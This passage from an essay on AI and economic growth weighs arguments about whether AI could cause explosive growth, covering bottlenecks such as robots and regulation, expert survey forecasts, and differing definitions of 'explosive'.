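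Erdil and Besiroglu raise a related difficulty with their own argument. A million extra human workers also eat, travel and rent flats, all of which counts towards world output. If AI workers' consumption doesn't count, their output has to reach people as a higher standard of living. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that giving everyone the life of a country's richest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude without new inventions. But rich people have large houses, gardens and staff, and without robots there wouldn't be enough builders, gardeners and cleaners for everyone to live that way.

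Some cognitive work would raise output very little, because people would use it against each other. Clancy gives the examples of rival advertisers, political parties, and companies in patent disputes. Cheap legal work might even slow construction, if developers and their neighbours both used AI to argue over every planning application.

### Many small obstacles

Clancy doesn't think any one of these bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth by itself. He expects a "billion little bottlenecks", with data holding back one industry, materials another and regulation a third. Industries with no such problem would grow quickly, but their products would become cheap and then make up only a small share of GDP.

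Erdil and Besiroglu's own ratings give his argument some support. They examine nine objections and rate five as unlikely to block explosive growth and four as very unlikely. Yet they put the odds of explosive growth at about even, so obstacles that are each unlikely to block it can together make it much less likely. For example, five independent obstacles that each had a 15% chance of preventing explosive growth would together have a 56% chance of preventing it.

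The combined chance that the obstacles block explosive growth would be lower if they had common causes. Erdil and Besiroglu think the most important common cause is how much problem-solving a large number of very capable AI systems could do. AI systems that could invent substitutes for scarce metals could probably also design better experiments and better robot hands. In the extreme case where the five obstacles always occurred together, the combined chance would be only 15%.

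Physical obstacles probably share a different cause as well. A shortage of capable robots would slow construction, mining and laboratory work at once, so the timing of robots matters more than its place as one of nine items on a list suggests.

### Forecasts from surveys

Economists' forecasts are far below 30%. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their mean estimate was 2.1%. But the questionnaire included growth rates only for the twentieth century and didn't mention AI, so the results are weak evidence of what the experts would expect if robots could do most jobs. Clancy and Besiroglu cite a later survey that did ask about AI. Only 20% of economic experts thought that AI from the next ten years would affect growth more than the internet had, and 61% were uncertain.

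*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey so far. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners questioned 560 people: 69 prominent economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 ordinary Americans. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Standard forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

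The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow case, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, 61% of the economists expected moderate or rapid progress. They gave the rapid case about a 14% chance and thought it could raise growth substantially.

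Even with rapid progress, their employment forecasts are far from full automation. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives the median forecasts for the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050. The share is now 62.6%, and it falls to 59.2% with slow progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. Even the pessimistic end of the rapid range, the 10th percentile, is 45.5%. These economists were forecasting growth in a world where around half of all adults are still in the labour force, so their forecasts don't dispute the growth rate in Davidson's thought experiment.

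The survey also can't show how much robots matter to these forecasts, because its rapid scenario combines physical and cognitive progress. No scenario matched the view of a respondent who expected highly capable software but limited robots. Future surveys could ask respondents to forecast growth in two cases, one where AI does all cognitive work and robots stay as they are, and another where robots also improve.

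### Different facts, dates and definitions

Better evidence could settle part of the dispute. The size of a boom without robots depends on σ and on how many people could move into physical work. Its length depends on when capable robots arrive, and growth after that depends on how fast factories can make them. Clancy and Besiroglu disagree mostly about the speed of automation, which for physical tasks depends on both the arrival of capable robots and the rate of production. We would learn more about this speed by measuring how quickly companies that already have good robots put them to use than by building another growth model.

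Other disagreements disappear once the time frames are clear. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which sceptics often cite, covers only the next ten years. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Acemoglu finds modest gains because firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks. Most evidence of savings comes from work that is easy for AI, so he also allows for smaller gains on harder tasks that depend on context. His estimate is based on which tasks generative AI can affect, so it mostly excludes physical work and doesn't depend on robots being impossible.

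Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes a similar view of the near future. It cites a calculation by Jones in which replacing all cognitive labour raises GDP by 19%, close to the 18% in the section on output, and expects changes of this size to take a few decades. Spread over 20 years, that gain would add a little under one percentage point to annual growth. In the calculation, people still do the physical work, so it describes an economy before capable robots arrive, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu's main forecast describes one afterwards.

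Macroeconomic data also support doubts about explosive growth in the near term. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests of whether fast progress in computing was leading to explosive growth, such as whether capital's share of income was rising. American data up to 2014 failed five of the tests, and the other two pointed to a date around 2100. Davidson takes this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before about 2040 but not later in the century. Vollrath (2023), in *Economic Growth Blog*, is more skeptical and answers the question of explosive growth with "No" in a subtitle.

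Erdil and Besiroglu don't expect explosive growth soon either. According to an introduction to their interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, their timelines are 2045 or later, and they find an intelligence explosion implausible but are convinced that explosive growth is coming. By then they had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a financial interest in the subject. Acemoglu's forecast for the next ten years is compatible with theirs for the rest of the century.

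Which side is right can also depend on how growth is defined. In his review of Davidson's report, Korinek suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy it trades with grows more slowly. A long lag in physical automation would look roughly like this. World output would include the virtual economy's production only to the extent that people bought it. Erdil and Besiroglu add that energy use, chip production or military strength could grow explosively even if measured output didn't, although all three would require a great deal of physical work.

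Whether a boom counts as explosive also depends on how long it has to last. An eightfold rise in output might be possible while people still did all the physical work. If it took eight years, growth would be 30% a year. That would meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, which requires only one such year, but not the one used in the *Asterisk* debate, which requires a decade. If the same rise took ten years, growth would be 23% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu wouldn't call that explosive, but Clancy would, because he takes ten times the past rate to mean 20%.
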